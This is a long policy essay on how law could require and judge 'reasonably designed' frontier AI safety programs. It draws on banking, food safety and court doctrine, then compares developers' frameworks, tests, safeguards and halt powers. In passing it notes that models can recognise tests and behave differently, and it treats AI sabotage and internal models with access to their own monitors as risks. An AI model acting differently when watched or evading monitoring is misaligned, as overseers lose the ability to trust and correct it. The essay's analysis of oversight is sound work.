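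A firm can satisfy a careless inspector with documents alone, which the law professor Kimberly Krawiec called "cosmetic compliance" in a 2003 article. Firms have a financial reason to do this, because a policy manual and a training course cost much less than turning away a lucrative client. Krawiec argued that little evidence showed internal compliance structures reduced misconduct, and that a legal system that rewards firms for having them encourages structures that merely look good.

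Courts can make this worse. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, without asking whether they worked. Employers had largely designed these procedures themselves, and as the procedures became common, judges came to see them as what the law required. The same could happen in AI if every developer publishes a similar framework and a court accepts the shared format as proof of reasonable care. The best legal answer is *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Learned Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard.

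In criminal cases, the US Justice Department has tried to direct attention away from a company's compliance manual. Its guidance tells prosecutors to ask whether the compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. These are the right questions, but prosecutors publish little about how they answer them, so it is hard to know how much the guidance has changed. Testing the controls directly is more reliable. A broker can do this by sending a dummy order through its system. An inspector could ask an AI developer to run a harmless simulation of a dangerous request, then watch how its safeguards respond.

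### A starved program: TD Bank

Some firms have a real program but underfund it. US banks must run an anti-money-laundering program "reasonably designed" to assure and monitor compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. It must include internal controls, independent testing, staff training and an officer in charge. In October 2024 TD Bank, the US business of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its program, and the group agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to several agencies.

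According to the Justice Department, TD's senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to rise from year to year, although the bank's profits and risks were growing. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018. It added no new scenarios to its transaction monitoring between 2014 and late 2022, and the system excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the clearing network that carries payroll and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

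Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts, and one of them gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

Weaker remedies had already failed. Federal regulators and TD's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring. In 2013 the bank paid a $37.5 million penalty for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. A bank that saves money every year by leaving its monitoring unchanged can treat an occasional penalty of that size as a cost of business.

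The 2024 settlements added outside monitors and a limit on growth. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, barred TD's two US banks from exceeding $434 billion in total assets. The Federal Reserve had imposed a similar cap on Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's staff opened accounts that customers had not requested, and lifted it in June 2025 after judging that the bank had made the required repairs. The repairs were slow, but the cap gave Wells Fargo a continuing reason to finish them, which a single fine does not. A comparable order for a frontier developer might prohibit larger training runs or new releases until it had fixed a specified fault.

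TD's case is encouraging in that prosecutors could point to the budget, the warnings and the unchecked transactions, without having to decide how sophisticated a bank's monitoring should be. A regulator could ask an AI developer for similar figures, such as how many of its AI agents' actions it monitors and how many alerts are waiting for review. But the authorities acted against TD only after years of warnings, and a similar delay would be far more dangerous if the neglected program were meant to prevent a catastrophe.

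### Defensive reporting

Other firms do too much of the wrong thing. Banks have to report transactions they suspect involve crime. A bank that misses a report may face a large penalty, but there is no penalty for filing a pointless one, and the law protects the bank if a customer sues over it. Banks therefore file when in doubt. In the 2023 financial year, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, more than 12,000 a day.

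The economist Előd Takáts modelled this behaviour in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A report is informative only if the bank has separated the more suspicious transactions from the rest. As penalties for missing a crime rise, the bank reports more and more transactions, until investigators can no longer use the reports to decide where to look. Harsher penalties can then reduce the number of crimes detected. Takáts suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report.

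A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that law enforcement followed up with large banks on a median of about 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. This probably understates the reports' value, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank, but it is consistent with the complaint that most of the reporting effort produces little.

The government has tried two remedies. In July 2024 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed that anti-money-laundering programs be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed", so that banks could move staff from routine paperwork to their riskiest customers. Banks objected that FinCEN had not explained how it would judge effectiveness. Their objection was fair. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the share a bank catches can't be measured. In October 2025 FinCEN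 and the banking regulators clarified that banks need not justify in writing each decision not to file a report. This saves some work but doesn't change the imbalance in penalties that leads banks to file too many reports.

Incident reporting laws for AI could also lead to over-reporting. If developers face fines for omitting incidents but no penalty for reporting too many, the agency may receive thousands of reports of trivial errors and miss a serious one, much as Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 automated emails. It would help to define reportable incidents narrowly, create a separate, less formal channel for near misses, and tell developers which of their reports were useful.

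### The case for applying this to AI

Coglianese and Crum, who advocate process duties for AI in general, cite the studies of pollution planning and juice safety as evidence that such duties reduce risk. They add that good results "are never guaranteed" and that firms may comply only superficially, so some form of auditing is necessary.

In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, but without hindsight the reviewer would have had to choose night driving from a long list of possible weaknesses. Reviewers of food safety plans have often missed more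 ordinary hazards.

The record supports Coglianese and Crum's choice of process duties better than it supports confidence in the results. The measured successes involved frequent harms, so firms and regulators could see what was working. In the pollution cases, firms could also save money. Catastrophic AI risk offers neither the frequent feedback nor the savings. Coglianese and Crum's more useful suggestion is to vary the strength of the duty, with more frequent monitoring, or even official approval of the safety plan, for systems that have already caused trouble. Short and Toffel's findings about firms with poor compliance records also support this approach.

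### What separates success from failure

A regulator's staff need to be able to judge whether a safety plan is good. USDA inspectors were continuously present in meat plants, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that they could check only whether a plant was following its plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. When the USDA sent specialists to study 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations at 44, including 42 that had not completed their hazard analysis. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. An AI agency would have only a few developers to review, but it would need specialists from the start because a five-year-old safety plan would be useless.

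Inspectors must also see the work itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors about once a year and usually examined one product line. On about half the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the duty began, most processors' plans still did not comply. A firm has little reason to record a hazard that an inspector is unlikely to find. Protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors watch tests as they happen both reduce this problem.

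Advance review can help when there is no agreed standard for a good plan. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved before using them, while the FDA, which had fewer resources per plant, checked plans afterwards. A regulator would have the resources to approve plans in advance for a handful of AI developers. This would also expose a weak plan before the developer had built a release schedule around it, though a regulator that had approved a plan might later be reluctant to admit it was inadequate.

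The duty has to be specific enough to enforce without requiring every firm to do the same thing. The FDA found a sensible compromise for seafood. Its detailed guidance gave processors a known way to comply, but they could use a different control if they established scientifically that it was adequate.

Regulators can combine a general duty with fixed rules for the hazards they understand. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, US pipeline operators must protect steel pipes against corrosion by an established electrical method, keep pressure below a limit set by a formula, and write their own plans to prevent damage from digging, because that danger varies from place to place. The same work reports that many small gas utilities struggled to write such plans and preferred simple instructions. Frontier developers do not have that excuse, because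 they can afford staff to write the plans.

Financial incentives matter most when a firm's interests diverge from the public's. The regulator then has to make neglect cost the firm more than it saves, and act on the first warning the firm ignores. The USDA had no uniform way of identifying repeated violations, so its inspectors did not record them consistently. To stop a failure like TD Bank's early, an agency needs a record of every warning it has given and the date by which the firm promised to act on it, and an official with authority to restrict the business if the firm misses that date.

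## Who decides whether a safety program is reasonable

The same safety program can satisfy one reviewer and fail with another. Suppose a frontier developer monitors only half of what its AI agents do, and nothing has gone wrong so far. A government examiner could find the gap on a routine visit, and a private assessor could find it if the developer gave enough access. A court would probably hear of it only after someone sued.

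| Judge | What they see | When | What they know | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiner | Records, staff and systems, whether or not anyone suspects a fault | Before harm, and repeatedly | Depends on whom the agency can hire | Repairs and, if the statute allows, restrictions |
| Private assessor | Whatever the law or its contract lets it see | Before harm | Often specialists in testing models | Usually nothing, so it reports to someone who can |
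| Court | The evidence that the parties present | Usually after a violation or an injury | Law, but seldom the technology | Changes in conduct, penalties and damages |
| Jury | The evidence that the judge admits | Usually after a violation or an injury | No special knowledge | A verdict and often damages, but no changes in conduct |

### Government examiners

Examiners can start work without an accident or complaint. When SEC staff examine an investment adviser, they ask for its policies and a sample of its records, interview the people who run its controls, and compare what they find. They can then send the firm a letter listing deficiencies and expect it to answer. They don't have to prove a violation to do this, so they can raise weaknesses that would be hard to take to court. At an AI developer, examiners could pick fifty alerts from the agent monitor and trace what happened to each one.

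ARI proposes permanent supervision by a standing federal team, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, instead of occasional visits. The team would examine each developer's safety practices while other federal staff tested the models. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a capability threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners can discover that the developer never ran the test. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict job moves between the regulator and the developers, since people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their views.

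Regulators with standing supervision of a company can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to correct them in time.

The emergency powers in current proposals would not fill this gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order restricting a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. ARI's version of the order would lapse after 72 hours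 unless the government asked a court to extend it. These limits are sensible for an emergency, but a neglected safety program can take years to repair, so examiners would also need the power to order repairs when no catastrophe is imminent.

### Private assessors

Governments may struggle to hire enough examiners, so several laws and bills rely on private ones. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, lets the state designate IVOs, the verification bodies also found in the FRONTIER Act. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO will need technical staff, sound methods and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

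No developer has to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that wants an assessment picks the IVO and may pay it market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The statute does not stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different IVO the next year. Each IVO must send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any developer.

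An early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these private bodies had certified its model, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. This is the better rule while nobody knows how good the assessors will be, because a jury can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

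A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the enacted law mentions no waiting period. The registry will identify auditors to customers, but only designation as an IVO is meant to show expertise. California's governor has told agencies to speed up work on both laws.

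The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO and would let the IVO see unredacted records at any time. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were staying independent of the AI industry. The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing and verification duties for catastrophic risk, so it could displace part of California's system.

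Under AB 1, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, so the developers could not choose who assesses them. An embedded evaluator could watch staff make a release decision, while a visiting auditor would have to reconstruct it from documents.

| Assessor | Who picks it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing federal team (ARI proposal) | The government | The government | The government |
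| IVO under SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, at market rates | The developer, while the state can end its designation |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed bodies | Not specified in the bill's summary | Not specified, though a federal official oversees licences |
| Embedded evaluator under AB 1 | The state | Not specified in the author's summary | Not specified in the author's summary |
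| Private verifiers in ARI's final phase | The developer picks one and the government assigns another | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | The regulator can withdraw accreditation, and rotation is compulsory |

### When the developer chooses

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit even when true emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report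 a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Rechecking also works better for pollution than for AI safeguards, because a second pollution reading can expose a false one. Two honest assessors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so a biased opinion would be harder to detect. This makes independent selection of assessors more important for AI.

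Evaluators of AI models can depend on developers for access as well as money. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaluators behave as subordinates of the developers and hope their work will be useful to them. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. For example, an evaluator that can only send questions to a finished model cannot tell whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's internal monitor. A legal right to inspect records, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce this dependence even if the developer still paid the evaluator.

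More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluation, Johnson (2026) reported for CalMatters in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

One remedy is to separate paying assessors from choosing them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help start. No single company could then punish an assessor by withholding the assessor's fee, but the companies might still do so together if they controlled the fund. ARI would have the regulator run the fund.

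ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer. The small number of frontier developers limits how low the cap can go. An IVO that earned all its revenue from five developers in equal shares would get 20 percent from each, so a 10 percent cap would force it to find other kinds of work.

Making assessors liable for bad reports would give them a reason to be careful, but it could also narrow what they are willing to assess. In *Independent Evaluations*, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites a commenter who thought auditors facing liability should stay close to yes-or-no questions. A cautious auditor might check whether the developer ran the test its framework promised but refuse to judge whether the test was good enough. That supports ARI's plan to leave the second judgment to the government.

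### Juries and the *Jarkesy* decision

If a federal agency wanted to fine a developer for an inadequate program, it might have to persuade a jury. The SEC used to bring many cases before its own administrative judges, and in one it fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had been entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "suits at common law", meaning the kinds of cases that English law courts, as opposed to courts of equity, heard in the eighteenth century. The Court held that the SEC's case qualified because a penalty meant to punish is a remedy that law courts provided, and because the fraud charge closely resembled the old private claim for fraud.

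The Court distinguished an earlier decision, *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let a federal agency impose penalties without a jury for breaches of workplace safety rules. Those rules contained detailed technical requirements with no counterpart in the older law.

A federal duty to run a reasonable AI safety program would fall somewhere between the two cases, and its wording may determine whether a jury or the agency applies it. A bare duty to take reasonable precautions looks much like negligence, which juries have long decided, so a developer facing a penalty would have a strong claim to a jury trial. A rule that required a working shutdown control on every model of a certain kind would look more like the rules in *Atlas Roofing*, and the agency would have a better chance of keeping the case in its own tribunal.

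*Jarkesy* leaves a regulator with several ways to act without a jury. Courts have traditionally left orders to change conduct to judges, so an agency that sought only to make a developer extend its monitoring, without a penalty, would not normally face a jury. A judge can also decide a case without a trial if the important facts are undisputed, as Judge Gallagher did in *Ambassador*. The Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that the judge may set the civil penalty even when a jury decides whether a defendant broke a federal law.

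The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so state cases follow different rules. California's constitution protects jury trials, but in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) the state's supreme court held that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. The court reasoned partly that applying the broad standard of unfairness required a judge's discretion. The ruling did not cover SB 53, but the attorney general could use similar reasoning to argue that a judge should decide whether a developer had violated it.

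A court may also rule on whether a safety program is reasonable before any federal duty exists. White reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it did not adequately secure and monitor models during testing.

### Who decides what the statute means

A second decision from the same week, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), affects how much an agency's own view of "reasonable" would count. A federal agency had required some herring boats to pay for observers on board, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute let the agency put observers on boats but did not clearly require these boats to pay for them. Lower courts had accepted the agency's reading under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

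In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view can still persuade them. Fishing companies brought the case, arguing that the law did not let the agency make them pay for observers on their boats. If Congress put evaluators inside AI companies without stating who paid for them, a developer could make a similar argument.

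*Loper Bright* affects a "reasonably designed" duty less than it may appear to, because Congress can still give an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act would expressly give a Commerce Department official the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so courts would probably uphold careful rules made under it. An agency that had to enforce a vague duty but could not write rules would have much less influence. *Loper Bright* also left in place the usual deference to agencies' findings of fact, such as a finding that a particular monitor misses half of all alerts.

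State courts need not follow *Loper Bright* when they interpret state statutes. California's courts weigh an agency's interpretation according to the circumstances, including the agency's expertise and how carefully it reached its view. They defer more to regulations the legislature authorised the agency to write.

### Judging after a disaster

No matter who interprets the law, people judge a precaution differently once they know what happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked participants about a city that could pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris might block the river and flood a riverside property. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another heard the same evidence at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Kamin and Rachlinski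 told both groups that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood in a year exceeded 10 percent.

At the hearing, 24 percent of participants thought the city should pay for the operator, while 57 percent of those at the trial found the city negligent for not having done so. Giving a third group instructions meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

A developer could therefore make a decision that most people would have approved at the time and still lose before a jury. Real jurors hear opposing lawyers and deliberate together, which might reduce hindsight bias, but trying the case before a judge would not remove it. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) told federal magistrate judges how an appeal had ended and asked which result had been most likely beforehand. The judges tended to choose the result they had been told about.

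The flood experiment does not show that the first group was right. People may also take too little care before a disaster, especially when a long run of safe releases makes a weak program look sound. An examiner who visits in a quiet year could therefore approve a weak program, and a jury that meets after a catastrophe could find a sound one unreasonable.

### How far experts agree

Expert judges would still disagree in many cases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. It estimated that humans would match the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model matched them 60 percent of the time, so a regulator short of experts could not yet hand this kind of judgment to an AI model.

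Choosing between research proposals differs from judging a company's safeguards, and experts would surely agree more often about a developer that had run no tests. But the figure suggests that the outcome of a close case could depend heavily on which expert decides it. Suppose each assessor has a 23 percent chance of approving a program that most experts would reject, and their errors are independent. A developer with such a program that consulted three assessors and published only the most favourable opinion would have a 54 percent chance of approval. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission, or by having the regulator assign the assessor.

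### Making the judgment fairer

A written record made before the outcome is known is better evidence than later memory. For a release decision, it could include the test results, the estimated risks, the safeguards the developer rejected and why, and any objections from staff. The record would show a jury what the developer knew and make it harder for the developer to invent a justification afterwards. But a frank memo can be strong evidence for a plaintiff, so lawyers may advise staff to write less. The law would therefore have to require the record and let a court draw conclusions against a developer that did not keep one.

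Approval in advance avoids hindsight more completely, because the official decides before anyone knows whether harm will follow. It also lets the developer know whether its program is acceptable. But officials face far more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one, so they may demand more precautions than the risk justifies. Approval is also based only on what the developer disclosed and what was known about the model's capabilities at the time, so it should lapse if that information turns out to have been wrong or incomplete.

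Courts can also limit themselves to reviewing the developer's reasoning, as US judges often do with company directors. Judges generally do not second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly, without a conflict of interest and on adequate information. In an AI case, the court would ask whether the developer gathered the relevant evidence, dealt with serious objections and reached a conclusion that a competent specialist could defend. A developer could then win even if experts were divided, but would lose if it had ignored its own red team, the staff or contractors who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

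The weakness of this approach is that a developer deciding whether to release a profitable model has a conflict of interest, and most of the people at risk are not its shareholders. The developer could also learn to write persuasive justifications for inadequate safeguards. A legislature could answer both objections by using one test for penalising past decisions and another for ordering future changes. A court would penalise the developer only if its reasoning was indefensible at the time, but a regulator that disagreed with a defensible decision could still order a specific change for the future. The public would then not have to rely on the developer's opinion of its own program, and this would be achieved without penalising the developer for failing to predict the regulator's opinion.

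## What a reasonably designed safety program would contain

Examiners, judges and juries would reach more consistent decisions if the law named the parts that every safety program must have. The table lists eleven such parts. Each is adapted from a duty that regulators or courts already apply to other businesses, and none limits how capable a model may be.

| Element | Adapted from | Records to request | Plain breach |
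|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | SEC compliance rule | Risks considered, with reasons for leaving any out | Ignoring a risk that staff had reported |
| Thresholds with reasons | Market Access Rule | The memo behind each threshold and each change | No reasons on file, or a change made only to let a release through |
| Capable tests | FTC Safeguards Rule | Test plans, full results and efforts to draw out hidden ability | No test for a danger the framework lists |
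| Working safeguards | Market Access Rule, and negligence law in *The T.J. Hooper* | Results of attacks on the safeguards | A crossed threshold that triggers nothing |
| Protection of weights | GDPR Article 32 and the FTC Safeguards Rule | Access lists, break-in tests and open warnings | A known hole left open |
| Control of internal use | Market Access Rule | A register of internal models, approvals and the share of activity monitored | An unassessed model with access to company systems |
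| Power to halt | The SEC's Knight Capital order | Names of those who can order a stop, and results of drills | No working way to stop a model |
| Staff and budget | The TD Bank case | Several years of budgets, vacancies and unanswered alerts | A frozen budget while warnings pile up |
| Accountable officer | SEC compliance rule for mutual funds | Terms of appointment, and decisions that overruled the officer | Nobody in charge, or an officer dismissed for objecting |
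| Incident response | The ICO's Capita penalty | Times of alerts and responses, and reports on causes | Serious alerts left unanswered past the developer's own deadline |
| Review | SEC compliance rule | Findings, repairs and completion dates | No review after a serious incident |

Three companies' frameworks show how much of this developers already promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, while its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies, reached version 3.1 in April.

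### Risks, thresholds and tests

A developer should assess every catastrophic risk it knows about or specialists have identified, and record why it left any out. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions in separate documents.

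Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. That omission would not automatically breach the standard, because a company may manage a risk under another policy. But an examiner would ask for the document explaining the choice, and a developer without one would have failed to assess a risk that its main competitor tracks.

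Before testing a model against a threshold, the developer needs to record why it set the threshold at that level. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives "meaningful" help to people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. An outsider cannot tell how much help counts as meaningful without seeing the reasoning behind the tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a more precise threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Anyone with the challenges can check that, but the developer would still have to explain why it chose eight hours.

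Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why exact wording matters. The company considers the threshold met if AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In its example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, a factor of 3 from more hardware times 3 from better methods. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, multiplying effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9).

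In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at a factor of 9. The tools would have doubled the pace, because a factor of 9 equals two years of progress at a factor of 3, but the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic wrote that a steady trend gives less reason to expect the runaway acceleration it wants the threshold to catch. An examiner could accept that reason and still ask which other control covers a company whose models do half of its research.

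Four months later Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, not on its current models. Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare, so a good standard should not require it to wait for proof.

Under a duty to have reasonable thresholds, a company can tell without a lawyer whether it has a threshold for a danger, whether anyone wrote down the reasons, and whether staff changed the number the week before a release. Developers may object that the duty is still too vague to follow, but the Third Circuit held in *Wyndham* that a civil law regulating business need not eliminate close cases. The objection is stronger when a developer has given careful reasons and a regulator simply prefers another number,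 but the regulator could then order a change without a penalty.

Tests must be able to reveal a dangerous ability if the model has one. They should include repeated attempts, because a model may fail at a task at first and succeed later. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts have about an 88 percent chance of revealing the ability. Anthropic (2026) discloses in its public log of changes to the policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as counting the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of badly underestimating its models to be low. Under a reasonable-design duty, that disclosure would count in the company's favour, but a second round of tests with the same gap would be hard to defend.

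OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as with the hacking abilities of its Astra model in August 2026, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* commits Google to protocols for detecting when a model reaches a critical level at any point in its life. METR's example is more specific about timing, calling for lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles and again before new teams or tools get access to the model.

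A developer would clearly breach the standard if it tested only a version of the model trained to refuse dangerous requests, because this would show whether the refusals work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Harder cases will arise because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. An examiner could not fault a developer for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved, but ignoring the problem when interpreting the results would be a fault.

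### Safeguards that take effect

When a model crosses a threshold, stronger safeguards should apply automatically, and the developer should have evidence that they work. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. An examiner would want a very similar record. Google commits to having plans for reducing severe risks ready before its models reach the relevant levels.

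Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse of its models for weapons. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a test of those classifiers in which the company aimed to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers, compared the results with those of programs run between April and September 2026, and marked the goal complete in October. This is good evidence that the company looks hard for weaknesses, but it does not show how many remain.

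*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Without a specified level, two developers could both promise "robust" classifiers even if one developer's classifiers stopped 99 percent of skilled attacks and the other's stopped 60 percent. A duty of reasonable design would let each developer set its own target but require it to state the target, explain it and measure the result.

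*The T.J. Hooper* lets a court hold a whole industry's practice inadequate, so courts would not have to settle for whatever most developers do, as critics might argue they would. Courts could still compare developers with one another, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve AI developers with published policies. The federal minimum that ARI proposes could follow the strongest proven practice, not the average.

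Anthropic already accepts a weaker version of this. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay a model in the meantime. A legal duty could require it to catch up before the next release. Such a duty works only when some developer has found a better safeguard. If every company neglects the same danger, a regulator has to show that a cheap precaution was available, as Judge Hand did with the radios.

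### Weights and internal use

To protect its model weights, a developer should decide which attackers it must keep out and use defences that can stop them. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs and hires outsiders to test its security. Its governance framework does not name the attackers these measures are meant to stop, so readers cannot judge whether they are enough. Google is more specific. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says that the April revision raised the company's security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from the second level of a scale published by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

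Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth RAND security level for the whole industry once models can help create new weapons or automate research, but does not commit to reaching it alone. The standard could not determine which level is right, but it could be used to check whether a developer that aimed to keep out criminal gangs had left a former employee's access open for a month.

Developers should also assess a model and put controls around it before their own staff or agents start using it for important work, a step missing from laws that focus on releases. A model inside the company may have access to code, computing power and the systems that monitor it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a review before internal deployment, along with monitoring and isolated environments called sandboxes. But Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that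 an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, and the model can be in use throughout.

OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases." The company tightened its practice in the summer, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as its Sol model, and whenever Astra uses tools.

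OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. A regulator could still require the documentation now. An examiner would then compare the dates of these documents with the register of internal models to find any model the developer began using before assessing it.

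### The power to halt

Named people should be able to stop a training run or a deployed model at any hour, quickly enough to limit the harm. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. This could take an hour in total, longer than Knight Capital's faulty trading lasted.

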